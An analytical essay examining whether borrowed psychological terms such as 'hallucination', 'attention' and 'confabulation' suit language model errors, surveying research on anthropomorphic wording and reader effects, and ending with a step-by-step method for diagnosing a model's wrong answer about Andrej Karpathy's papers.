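In the brain sciences, learning means acquiring or changing behaviour or mental contents through experience. If experience has to be conscious, and language models aren't conscious, they don't learn. Floridi and Nobre also quote a definition of attention as the "concentration of awareness" on one thing to the exclusion of others. In a transformer, attention is a calculation that gives the words in the context window different weights. The reasoning that rules out "hallucination" also rules out "attention" for a model without awareness.

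Floridi and Nobre largely accept this result, calling the similarities between the two kinds of attention "superficial and negligible". But they also give a technical definition of attention as prioritising the signals relevant to guiding behaviour in the current context. That definition doesn't mention awareness, and it is much closer to what attention heads do. In Gong's n-back experiments, for example, one could ask whether the heads gave most weight to the letter the task required.

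Pantsar and Fabry say that borrowing terms can improve understanding and that each metaphor needs its own assessment. If so, the absence of consciousness isn't enough to rule out "hallucination", just as it isn't enough to rule out "attention".

A better reason to treat these words differently is that engineers can compute attention weights and see how training changes a network, but Kim and colleagues found no comparable agreement on what counts as a hallucination. For technical writing, this objection is more serious than the lack of perceptual experience, though a precise definition would answer it.

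The history of some memory terms also makes them hard to assign to one field. Calderon and colleagues took "encoding" from the study of human memory, but Floridi and Nobre list it among the terms that the brain sciences took from information theory and computer science, along with "channel", "capacity" and "circuit". The psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote in 1967 that studying human cognition was like trying to discover how someone had programmed a computer. "Encoding" has therefore gone from machines to people and back to machines, so an objection to applying human terms to computers has less force against it than against "hallucination".

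### Words with two useful meanings

A precise definition may not help if readers never see it. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from words that mean one thing to specialists and another to everyone else. Polysemy means having several related meanings. It becomes strategic when a speaker can convey one meaning while remaining free to deny it. LaCroix and colleagues call the AI version "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

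One example is a 2025 headline, "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". In the narrow technical sense of "hallucinate", the claim is that models say false things less often than people do. Readers can also take it as a comparison of two minds, one more reliable than the other. If someone objects that a model has no mind, a defender of the wording can reply that "hallucinate" only meant "produce errors".

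LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that speakers always intend the misunderstanding. They think it is enough that it is foreseeable and that funding, publicity and news coverage reward the more exciting meaning. They don't accept scare quotes or footnotes as an excuse. Pantsar and Fabry cite one such footnote in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledges that "hallucinations" may suggest human qualities, though the report continues to use the word. They suspect a commercial motive, since the term may disguise a weakness in the product. That seems doubtful, because a company trying to hide a weakness could have chosen a much milder word.

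The argument about incentives is plausible, but LaCroix and colleagues support it with examples and don't measure how readers understood them. Their criterion is also very broad, because almost any everyday word with a technical definition will foreseeably mislead someone. Their list of terms to replace includes "inference" as well as "superintelligence".

A related objection is that mental terms obscure who is responsible for an error. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* contrasts saying that a system "decided" something with saying that a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. The second version identifies someone who could have acted differently. This is a good reason to name the company in a news report about a harmful error, but a reporter can do that and still use mental terms, for example by writing that a company released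 a model it knew would hallucinate.

LaCroix and colleagues accept that some metaphors have been productive. Psychologists' work on learning from rewards influenced a family of computer algorithms, and neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal of the gap between expected and actual reward. They think this borrowing worked because researchers kept it provisional and limited to a specific problem. It also happened mostly among experts, whereas "hallucination" now appears in newspapers and product descriptions.

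### Seeing people as language models

Borrowing can also change how people describe themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title word for "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". People who hold this belief mistakenly infer that because human and machine language are similar, the processes behind them are similar too. Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People may extend an analogy from language to thought in general, or they may pick up terms such as "training data" and "pattern completion" as a fashionable way of talking about the mind.

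In Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that when language models are criticized as "stochastic parrots", some people suggest that humans may be no more than that. He thinks this reply leaves out lived experience, consciousness and what people are made of.

Capraro accepts some comparisons between people and language models, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Hinton's account of remembering therefore isn't LLMorphism just because it compares people with models. It would become LLMorphism if someone inferred from it that human thought as a whole is text generation.

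Some of the possible harms are practical. Capraro suggests, for instance, that a clinician who treats patients mainly as sources of text might overlook one who speaks fluently but is visibly getting worse. He presents these harms as hypotheses and says that nobody yet has direct evidence of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has.

Replacing mental terms for machines might not stop people from describing themselves in machine terms. Most of the vocabulary that Capraro expects people to apply to themselves is already technical, including "prompting" and "next-token prediction". Someone who insists that models only complete patterns can still conclude that people do the same.

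### Likeness in function

The most common defence of mental metaphors is that two systems can do similar things without having similar experiences. De Boer and colleagues used this argument to defend applying the word "hallucination" to the speech-recognition system Whisper, without suggesting that it hears anything.

In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) allow that the behaviour of AI systems can support functional or "as-if" talk of goals, memory and inference. They think that whether a system also has consciousness or understanding is a separate question, to be answered for each capacity individually.

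A functional comparison is more useful than a loose resemblance because it can still be wrong. Pantsar and Fabry's best argument against "confabulation" challenges a comparison of this kind. They cite an emerging consensus that human confabulation is largely an unconscious attempt to make sense of events that matter to the person, and they find no evidence that chatbots do anything similar. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious. It is a reason not to call every invented birthday a confabulation, but it matters less for the narrower comparison with monitoring, which concerns only whether a system withholds an answer when it lacks the information.

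The defence works best when a writer states which function the two systems share. A reader who sees only "the chatbot confabulated" cannot tell whether the writer meant an unchecked answer, a gap in memory or a sincere belief.

### Can the words lose their origins?

These objections may not matter once people get used to the new meanings. Floridi and Nobre give the examples of "sunrise", which we still say although hardly anyone believes the sun goes round the earth, and "horsepower". The engineer James Watt set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute to show customers how his steam engines compared with horses. People still use the unit without thinking that engines work like horses.

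McDermott described an AI program whose name lost its associations only after it had misled people. In a passage that Calvin University reproduces, he wrote that by 1976 "GPS" had become a "colorless term" for a program that solved puzzles in a rather stupid way. The letters originally stood for "General Problem Solver", a name that he thought had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He would have called the program the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

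"Hallucination" may take longer than "horsepower" did to lose its original associations. Horsepower had a numerical definition that anyone could check, while researchers still use "hallucination" for several different faults. The older meaning is also still in daily use, so a psychiatrist who dictates notes to transcription software may need the word for both a patient's symptom and the software's error.

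Critics disagree about whether anyone can speed up the change in language. Floridi and Nobre compare language to a current that nobody can swim against successfully. Bender and Inie think trying is worth the effort, because people learn patterns of speech from one another and an awkward phrase can become normal if enough people keep using it.

Researchers have increasingly described language technology in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a word such as "system" or "model". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if the human pronouns fitted better in at least one sentence. The share of such abstracts in a large archive of papers on language technology rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. The method detects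 human-like phrasing, which may not reflect what the researchers believe. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to rely less on human comparisons and consider alternatives too, but not to abandon the comparisons, which they say have helped researchers to characterise hallucinations, among other things.

### What a reader learns from the replacements

Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by calling an output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". A user who only needs to know that an answer is unreliable would lose very little. Someone trying to fix the model would lose more, because these words don't distinguish between a guessed birthday, a repeated misconception and a failure to recall a fact that the model could have recalled if the question had been worded differently.

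AI researchers have had this trouble with neutral names before. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's alternative to "artificial intelligence" was "Complex Information Processing". Floridi and Nobre quote John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", on why the alternative didn't catch on. He said it didn't identify the field, because anyone could say that their information was complex.

Even plain words are disputed. Pantsar and Fabry consider "issue" more accurate than "error", because a system working as designed can give a false answer. Bender and Inie reject "mistake", along with "make up" and "ignore". They would describe what a person uses a system to do, and call the system "good for" a task instead of "good at" it.

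Applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy's papers, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Description | Where it comes from | What a reader learns | What is missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factually incorrect" | Pantsar and Fabry | The answer is false | The cause, and whether the error would recur |
| "Fabrication" | Robin Emsley | The answer is false and the model produced it | It suggests intent, and the paper is real |
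| "Output divergence from training distribution" | LaCroix and colleagues | There is a statistical cause | It may be the wrong cause |
| "A user ran Claude to find a paper by Karpathy, and the output named someone else's" | Modelled on Bender and Inie's advice | The task, the person doing it and the fault in the output | The cause |
| "Repeated error" | The kind of error that Tan and colleagues studied | The same wrong answer keeps coming back | One has to run the question several times to find out |
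| "Recall failure" | Calderon and colleagues | The fact is in the weights, but questions don't reliably bring it out | It needs a separate test, and the term comes from memory research |

LaCroix and colleagues offer their phrase as a literal description, but elsewhere they say that a model inventing a citation is producing a "statistically-likely sequence given its training distribution". The second description is closer to Kalai and colleagues' explanation of errors in base models. LaCroix and colleagues' replacement for "introspection" has a similar problem. It means that a model doesn't access its internal states when it describes them, although experiments with injected concepts suggest that it sometimes does. Technical wording can build in an answer to an open question as easily as the name UNDERSTAND did.

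Mechanical language uses metaphor too. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* describes an AI system as "crunching numbers" and acknowledges that this is also a metaphor. Glessmer (2026), who writes about teaching, plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. That may be useful when a university is deciding what to buy, but it doesn't help explain why a model named the wrong paper.

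The last two rows of the table are the most informative for that purpose, and only one of them borrows from psychology. A developer could avoid psychological terms entirely by writing that the model named the wrong paper in nine runs out of ten, but supplied the right title when completing an article about Karpathy. This takes longer to write than "hallucination", and the developer would need much more time to establish the facts.

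## Whether the choice of metaphor changes research and debugging

Someone who calls a model's error a recall failure will probably run different tests from someone who calls it a lie. That doesn't prove the word made the difference, since a researcher may choose a method first and then a word to suit it. People who claim that metaphors shape research may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

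- **The metaphor goes together with a method.** Researchers who use the word also tend to use the method. Counting papers can show this.
- **The metaphor inspired the method.** Researchers got the idea from the comparison. To show this, one needs a record of where the idea came from, or some detail of the method that only the comparison explains.
- **The metaphor discouraged other methods.** Researchers would have tried something else if they had used another word. This needs a comparison with similar researchers who did use another word.

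### Filters and statisticians in psychology

Fernandez-Duque and Johnson argue in *Attention Metaphors* (1999) that a few metaphors have defined research on human attention. In one of their examples, the psychologist Donald Broadbent borrowed ideas from telephone engineering in 1958 and compared attention to a filter in front of a channel with limited capacity.

Psychologists could draw predictions from what they knew about filters. Two separate channels are harder to filter out than one, so a person repeating a speech heard in one ear should find it harder to ignore distracting speeches from two places than from one. Anne Treisman confirmed this in 1964. The theory had only one channel behind the filter, so it ruled out divided attention. According to the theory, people who seemed to attend to two things at once were switching between them.

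This is good evidence that the metaphor inspired research, because Broadbent said where his ideas came from. It is weaker evidence that the metaphor discouraged other research, since psychologists did test whether people could do two things at once, partly because the filter implied that they couldn't. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson's claim that discarding such metaphors would destroy the field is also hard to assess without a group of attention researchers who didn't use them.

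Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, comes closer to such a comparison. He argues that psychologists modelled the mind on their own statistical methods. Few experimental psychologists used significance tests before 1940, but by 1955 more than 80 percent of experimental articles in leading journals used them or similar methods. Theories of the mind as a statistician then became popular. In signal detection theory, for example, a person listening for a faint tone weighs the evidence like a statistician testing a hypothesis. Researchers began to record two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and to ask what made people more willing to report a tone. The d′ score in Gong's n-back experiments comes from this theory.

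In 1927, L. L. Thurstone published a model of perception with equivalent mathematics, but he didn't picture the mind as a statistician. Neither he nor his followers added a decision criterion or weighed the costs of the two errors. The same mathematics led to different questions without the metaphor, as one would expect if the metaphor mattered. Egon Brunswik compared perceivers to statisticians in the 1940s, before significance tests were standard, and most of his colleagues rejected the idea. But Gigerenzer knows of only one case of each kind, and much else in psychology changed between the 1920s and the 1950s.

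He also thinks that psychologists carried over bad habits along with the tools. Their textbooks taught statistics as if each problem had one correct answer, and he finds the same assumption in research on errors of judgement. In a well-known problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. If the city's proportions are the right starting point, the probability that she is right is

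(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

People typically answer 0.80, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman counted as an error. But 0.80 is correct if one starts by assuming the two colours are equally likely, and Gigerenzer points out that statisticians can defend this assumption too.

Kalai and colleagues' comparison of a language model to a student taking an exam may have a similar origin, since developers already evaluated models with exam-like tests. The comparison fits questions with one right answer, but how to apply it to a long, partly true biography is less clear.

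### What papers on hallucination test

Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, all on text-based models and published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35 percent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40 percent as any factual error, 21 percent as output unfaithful to a source, and 4 percent as output that contradicts itself. Only 23 percent both used one of the two factual definitions and distinguished hallucination from uncertainty, and some of those acknowledged the difference but did nothing about it.

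Kim and colleagues also checked whether researchers who concluded that a model needed new knowledge had first tried asking the question another way. They highlight a subset of 31 papers, but their lists allow the same count for all 91:

| Conclusion about the errors | Tested other wordings | Did not test them, or the test did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing them fully needs new knowledge | 7 | 41 |
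| New knowledge is not needed | 34 | 9 |

The association is strong. Researchers tested other wordings in 79 percent of the papers that found no need for new knowledge, but in only 15 percent of those that found such a need. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers often turn to a laborious remedy before trying an easy test.

Some of the classifications are doubtful, though. Kim and colleagues list a study of narrativity by Sui and colleagues among the papers concluding that errors need new knowledge, although the study defended the value of such errors. They also include *The Illusion of Progress*, which was about how to score error detectors. Other papers in that group introduced sets of test questions, such as HaluEval, and had no particular remedy to justify.

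The audit can't show that the word "hallucination" caused any of this, because every paper has it in the title. If anything, the almost even split between 48 and 43 suggests that the word doesn't commit researchers to one approach. A better test would compare these papers with others on the same tasks, from the same years, that use the term "factual errors" or "confabulation" instead.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before telling them about the new categories. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did this. When asked to select every dimension that mattered for classifying hallucinations, 19 selected the distinction between a model lacking the relevant knowledge and misapplying it. Kim and colleagues call this the most important dimension to researchers, but the respondents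 didn't rank their choices.

The sample is small and consists of volunteers, but nearly all of them used the word "hallucination" and still saw the distinction. This is evidence against the idea that the word prevents researchers from seeing it. Something else must explain why so few acted on the distinction. The usual test collections may be one reason, because they mark each answer only as right or wrong.

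### Psychiatric treatments and older fixes

De Boer and colleagues suggest that psychiatric treatment could guide efforts to reduce models' errors. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient who hears voices may learn to ask herself "Does this make sense?" and "Do others perceive this too?" De Boer and colleagues compare the first question to having a model reason step by step and re-examine its output, or to measuring semantic entropy. They compare the second to having several models criticise one another's answers. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, is the counterpart of checking against the outside world.

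De Boer and colleagues describe these as strategies "inspired by clinical reality testing", but all of them are older than their article, which appeared in June 2026. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and Jason Wei and colleagues described step-by-step prompting in 2022. Semantic entropy and debates between models followed in 2023. De Boer and colleagues also list temperature control, which takes its name and formula from physics. They acknowledge in their conclusion that both fields "already use" such strategies. There is no sign that the psychiatric comparison inspired these fixes.

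A late comparison could still suggest how to improve a method. A patient who hears voices benefits from asking other people because they don't hear the same voices. By analogy, a developer should check a model's answers with a second model that makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely repeat the same error, which is encouraging for this approach. But an engineer could have reached the same conclusion from statistics, because independent checks catch more errors than correlated ones.

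De Boer and colleagues also apply the comparison from models to patients. Giving a model more computation often reduces its errors, and they suggest that better sleep and less stress may similarly help patients catch their own. Psychiatrists already recommend both, mainly to improve general functioning. The comparison adds a hypothesis about why they might help, which researchers could test by checking whether patients confabulate less as their sleep improves.

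Psychology inspired some of the experiments on language models. Researchers probably wouldn't have asked a model to match letters n places back if psychologists hadn't given people that test. Psychology's influence on the semantic illusions category is less clear. Kim and colleagues took the name from research on the Moses question, but by their own count, 41 of the 91 papers had already tested whether errors survive rewording, so the comparison may have suggested the category but not the technique.

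### Human-like assumptions in research methods

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that human comparisons narrow research even when no one uses a word like "hallucination". They identify an assumption at each of five stages in developing and using a model:

| Stage | Human-like assumption | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What suits people, such as reasoning in words, also suits models | Let the model reason in its internal activity without putting each step into words |
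| Alignment (making models safe and helpful) | Models should reason about human values | Write detailed specifications for each role a model plays |
| Evaluation | Tests made for people measure models well | Design tests around the known weaknesses of next-word prediction |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like intentions behind it | Treat the behaviour as a simulation or role-play |
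| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Give users structured forms that show what the system can do |

They accept that some of these assumptions have been productive. Step-by-step prompting, for example, resembles the way people work through problems, and it improved models' performance. But they cite a 2022 study in which examples made of random tokens helped models as much as step-by-step prompting did. A human comparison can therefore suggest a successful method without correctly explaining why it works.

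They argue that the word "hallucination" hides the cause of the errors, which they trace to next-word prediction, and may limit the remedies people consider. Their concrete example of a limited remedy concerns flattery, where a developer who thinks of a model as a sycophant might write a prompt about independence or self-assertion. They give no comparable example of researchers overlooking a remedy for false answers because of the word "hallucination". They also claim that readers label an output a hallucination based on whether it is useful, not whether it is correct. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' audit, in which three-quarters of the papers defined hallucination as some kind of factual error.

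The alternatives in the table come from published research, so human comparisons didn't stop everyone from exploring them. Ibrahim and Cheng claim that they remain under-explored, but showing this would require some estimate of how much attention each one deserves. They also found that, by December 2024, 48 percent of abstracts about large language models contained at least one sentence that described a system in human-like terms. In a separate collection of papers on language technology, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates of such language. That result is awkward for their claim, since interpretability researchers study the inner workings of models and human-like language evidently doesn't prevent them from doing so.

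### Does the wording affect readers?

The best-known experiments on metaphor and choice of remedy are about crime. In 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a beast preying on a city were more inclined to propose tougher enforcement, while those who read about it as a virus infecting the city were more inclined to propose social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor, and found no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since the original study, so the experimental materials needed updating.

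Freire and colleagues argue that descriptions of AI influence how people understand it and what roles they allow it to have. The most direct test so far gives little support to this claim. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States read edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version included the claim that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much their answers changed. They analysed 815 responses, with 162 to 191 people in each of the four main groups.

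Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors:

BF = P(results | an effect) / P(results | no effect)

A factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. A factor below 1 favours no effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The measures included who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace workers.

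To check whether an article could change people's answers in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Human-like wording had no apparent effect on either measure, which is the study's most convincing evidence against such an effect. On three other measures, including the responsibility of developers, the evidence favoured no change even after the warnings, so the lack of a wording effect on those is less informative.

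The study doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years. Its results are consistent with earlier work by some critics of human-like language. In a 2024 survey of 954 people, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues found that human-like product descriptions didn't make readers trust AI systems more overall.

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) suggests that the human comparison is built into the chat window. Users take turns with the model as they would with a friend, and wait while it appears to think. In January 2026, ChatGPT greeted users with "Where should we begin?", while Claude's warning that it could make mistakes was in the smallest type on the screen. If using chatbots already gives people a strong impression of a person, rewording an article may have little effect. However, So and colleagues didn't test this design argument on users. The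 argument also wouldn't explain why wording made so little difference for recommendation systems, which people don't normally chat with.

Unlike participants in the crime experiments, readers in these AI experiments did not have to explain an error or choose a remedy. Researchers could test the effect on debugging more directly by giving developers the same false answer, telling some that the model hallucinated and others that it bluffed or failed to recall a fact, and recording what each group checked first.

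### From metaphor to first test

Even without such an experiment, one can set out what each metaphor would naturally lead a person to try:

| Metaphor | Suspected cause | First method tried | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The output has lost touch with its source or the facts | Supply documents | The model may already have the information |
| Confabulation, as gap-filling | The fact is missing from the weights | Repeat the question and see how much the answers vary | Errors that are the same every time |
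| Failed monitoring | A check wrongly lets the answer through | Find and alter the signal inside the model | Why the model gave that particular answer |
| Forgetting | The fact is stored but hard to recall | Reword the question or add cues | Lucky guesses |
| Storage | The wrong fact is stored in some location | Edit the weights there | Implied facts and negations |
| Being misinformed | The training text was wrong | Search and correct the training data | Errors that arise even from accurate data |
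| Bluffing | Training rewarded guesses | Penalise wrong answers | Errors made with high confidence |
| Lying | The output contradicts the model's own information | Compare the output with a probe | Honest mistakes |

A developer investigating Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy, which credited him with the ImageNet paper, wouldn't have to choose one row. She could start with tests that need only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs:

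1. **Record and repeat.** She saves the prompt, the settings and any available token probabilities, then runs the prompt ten times. Several different wrong titles would suggest guessing. The ImageNet title ten times out of ten would have a semantic entropy of zero, so she would need other tests to learn more.
2. **Reword the question.** Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases at a low temperature. She also tries a version that permits "I don't know". If one wording produces a paper that Karpathy did write, the model may have the information. But any of his papers would count as correct, so a lucky guess is easier here than with a birthday.
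3. **Reverse the question.** She asks who wrote the ImageNet paper. If the model correctly names Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, it has information that conflicts with its first answer. A false credit in the training data then becomes a less likely explanation. The conflict wouldn't make the answer a lie, since nothing suggests that it served a purpose.
4. **Add a cue.** She gives the model a passage about one of Karpathy's papers that stops just before the title. A correct completion would point to a failure of recall. She can then check whether letting the model reason first also brings out the title.
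5. **Supply the information.** She puts a list of Karpathy's publications in the prompt. If the model now answers correctly, a search tool would probably fix the error, whatever caused it. If it still names the ImageNet paper, more documents won't help.
6. **Change the scoring.** She states that a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. If the model now declines, it can make some use of its own uncertainty, and the usual scoring may have encouraged the guess. If it gives the same title, it may be confidently wrong, or it may simply not respond to the stated penalty.
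7. **Look inside.** With access to the network, she can alter the features that respond to familiar names and see whether the model declines.

The best order depends on her goal. If she is building a chatbot for a library, she can reasonably go straight to supplying the information, because her users need the right title more than a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues' complaint about skipping the rewording test applies mainly to researchers who draw conclusions about what a model lacks. The library's developer may still want the other tests later, when a search finds nothing and the model answers anyway.
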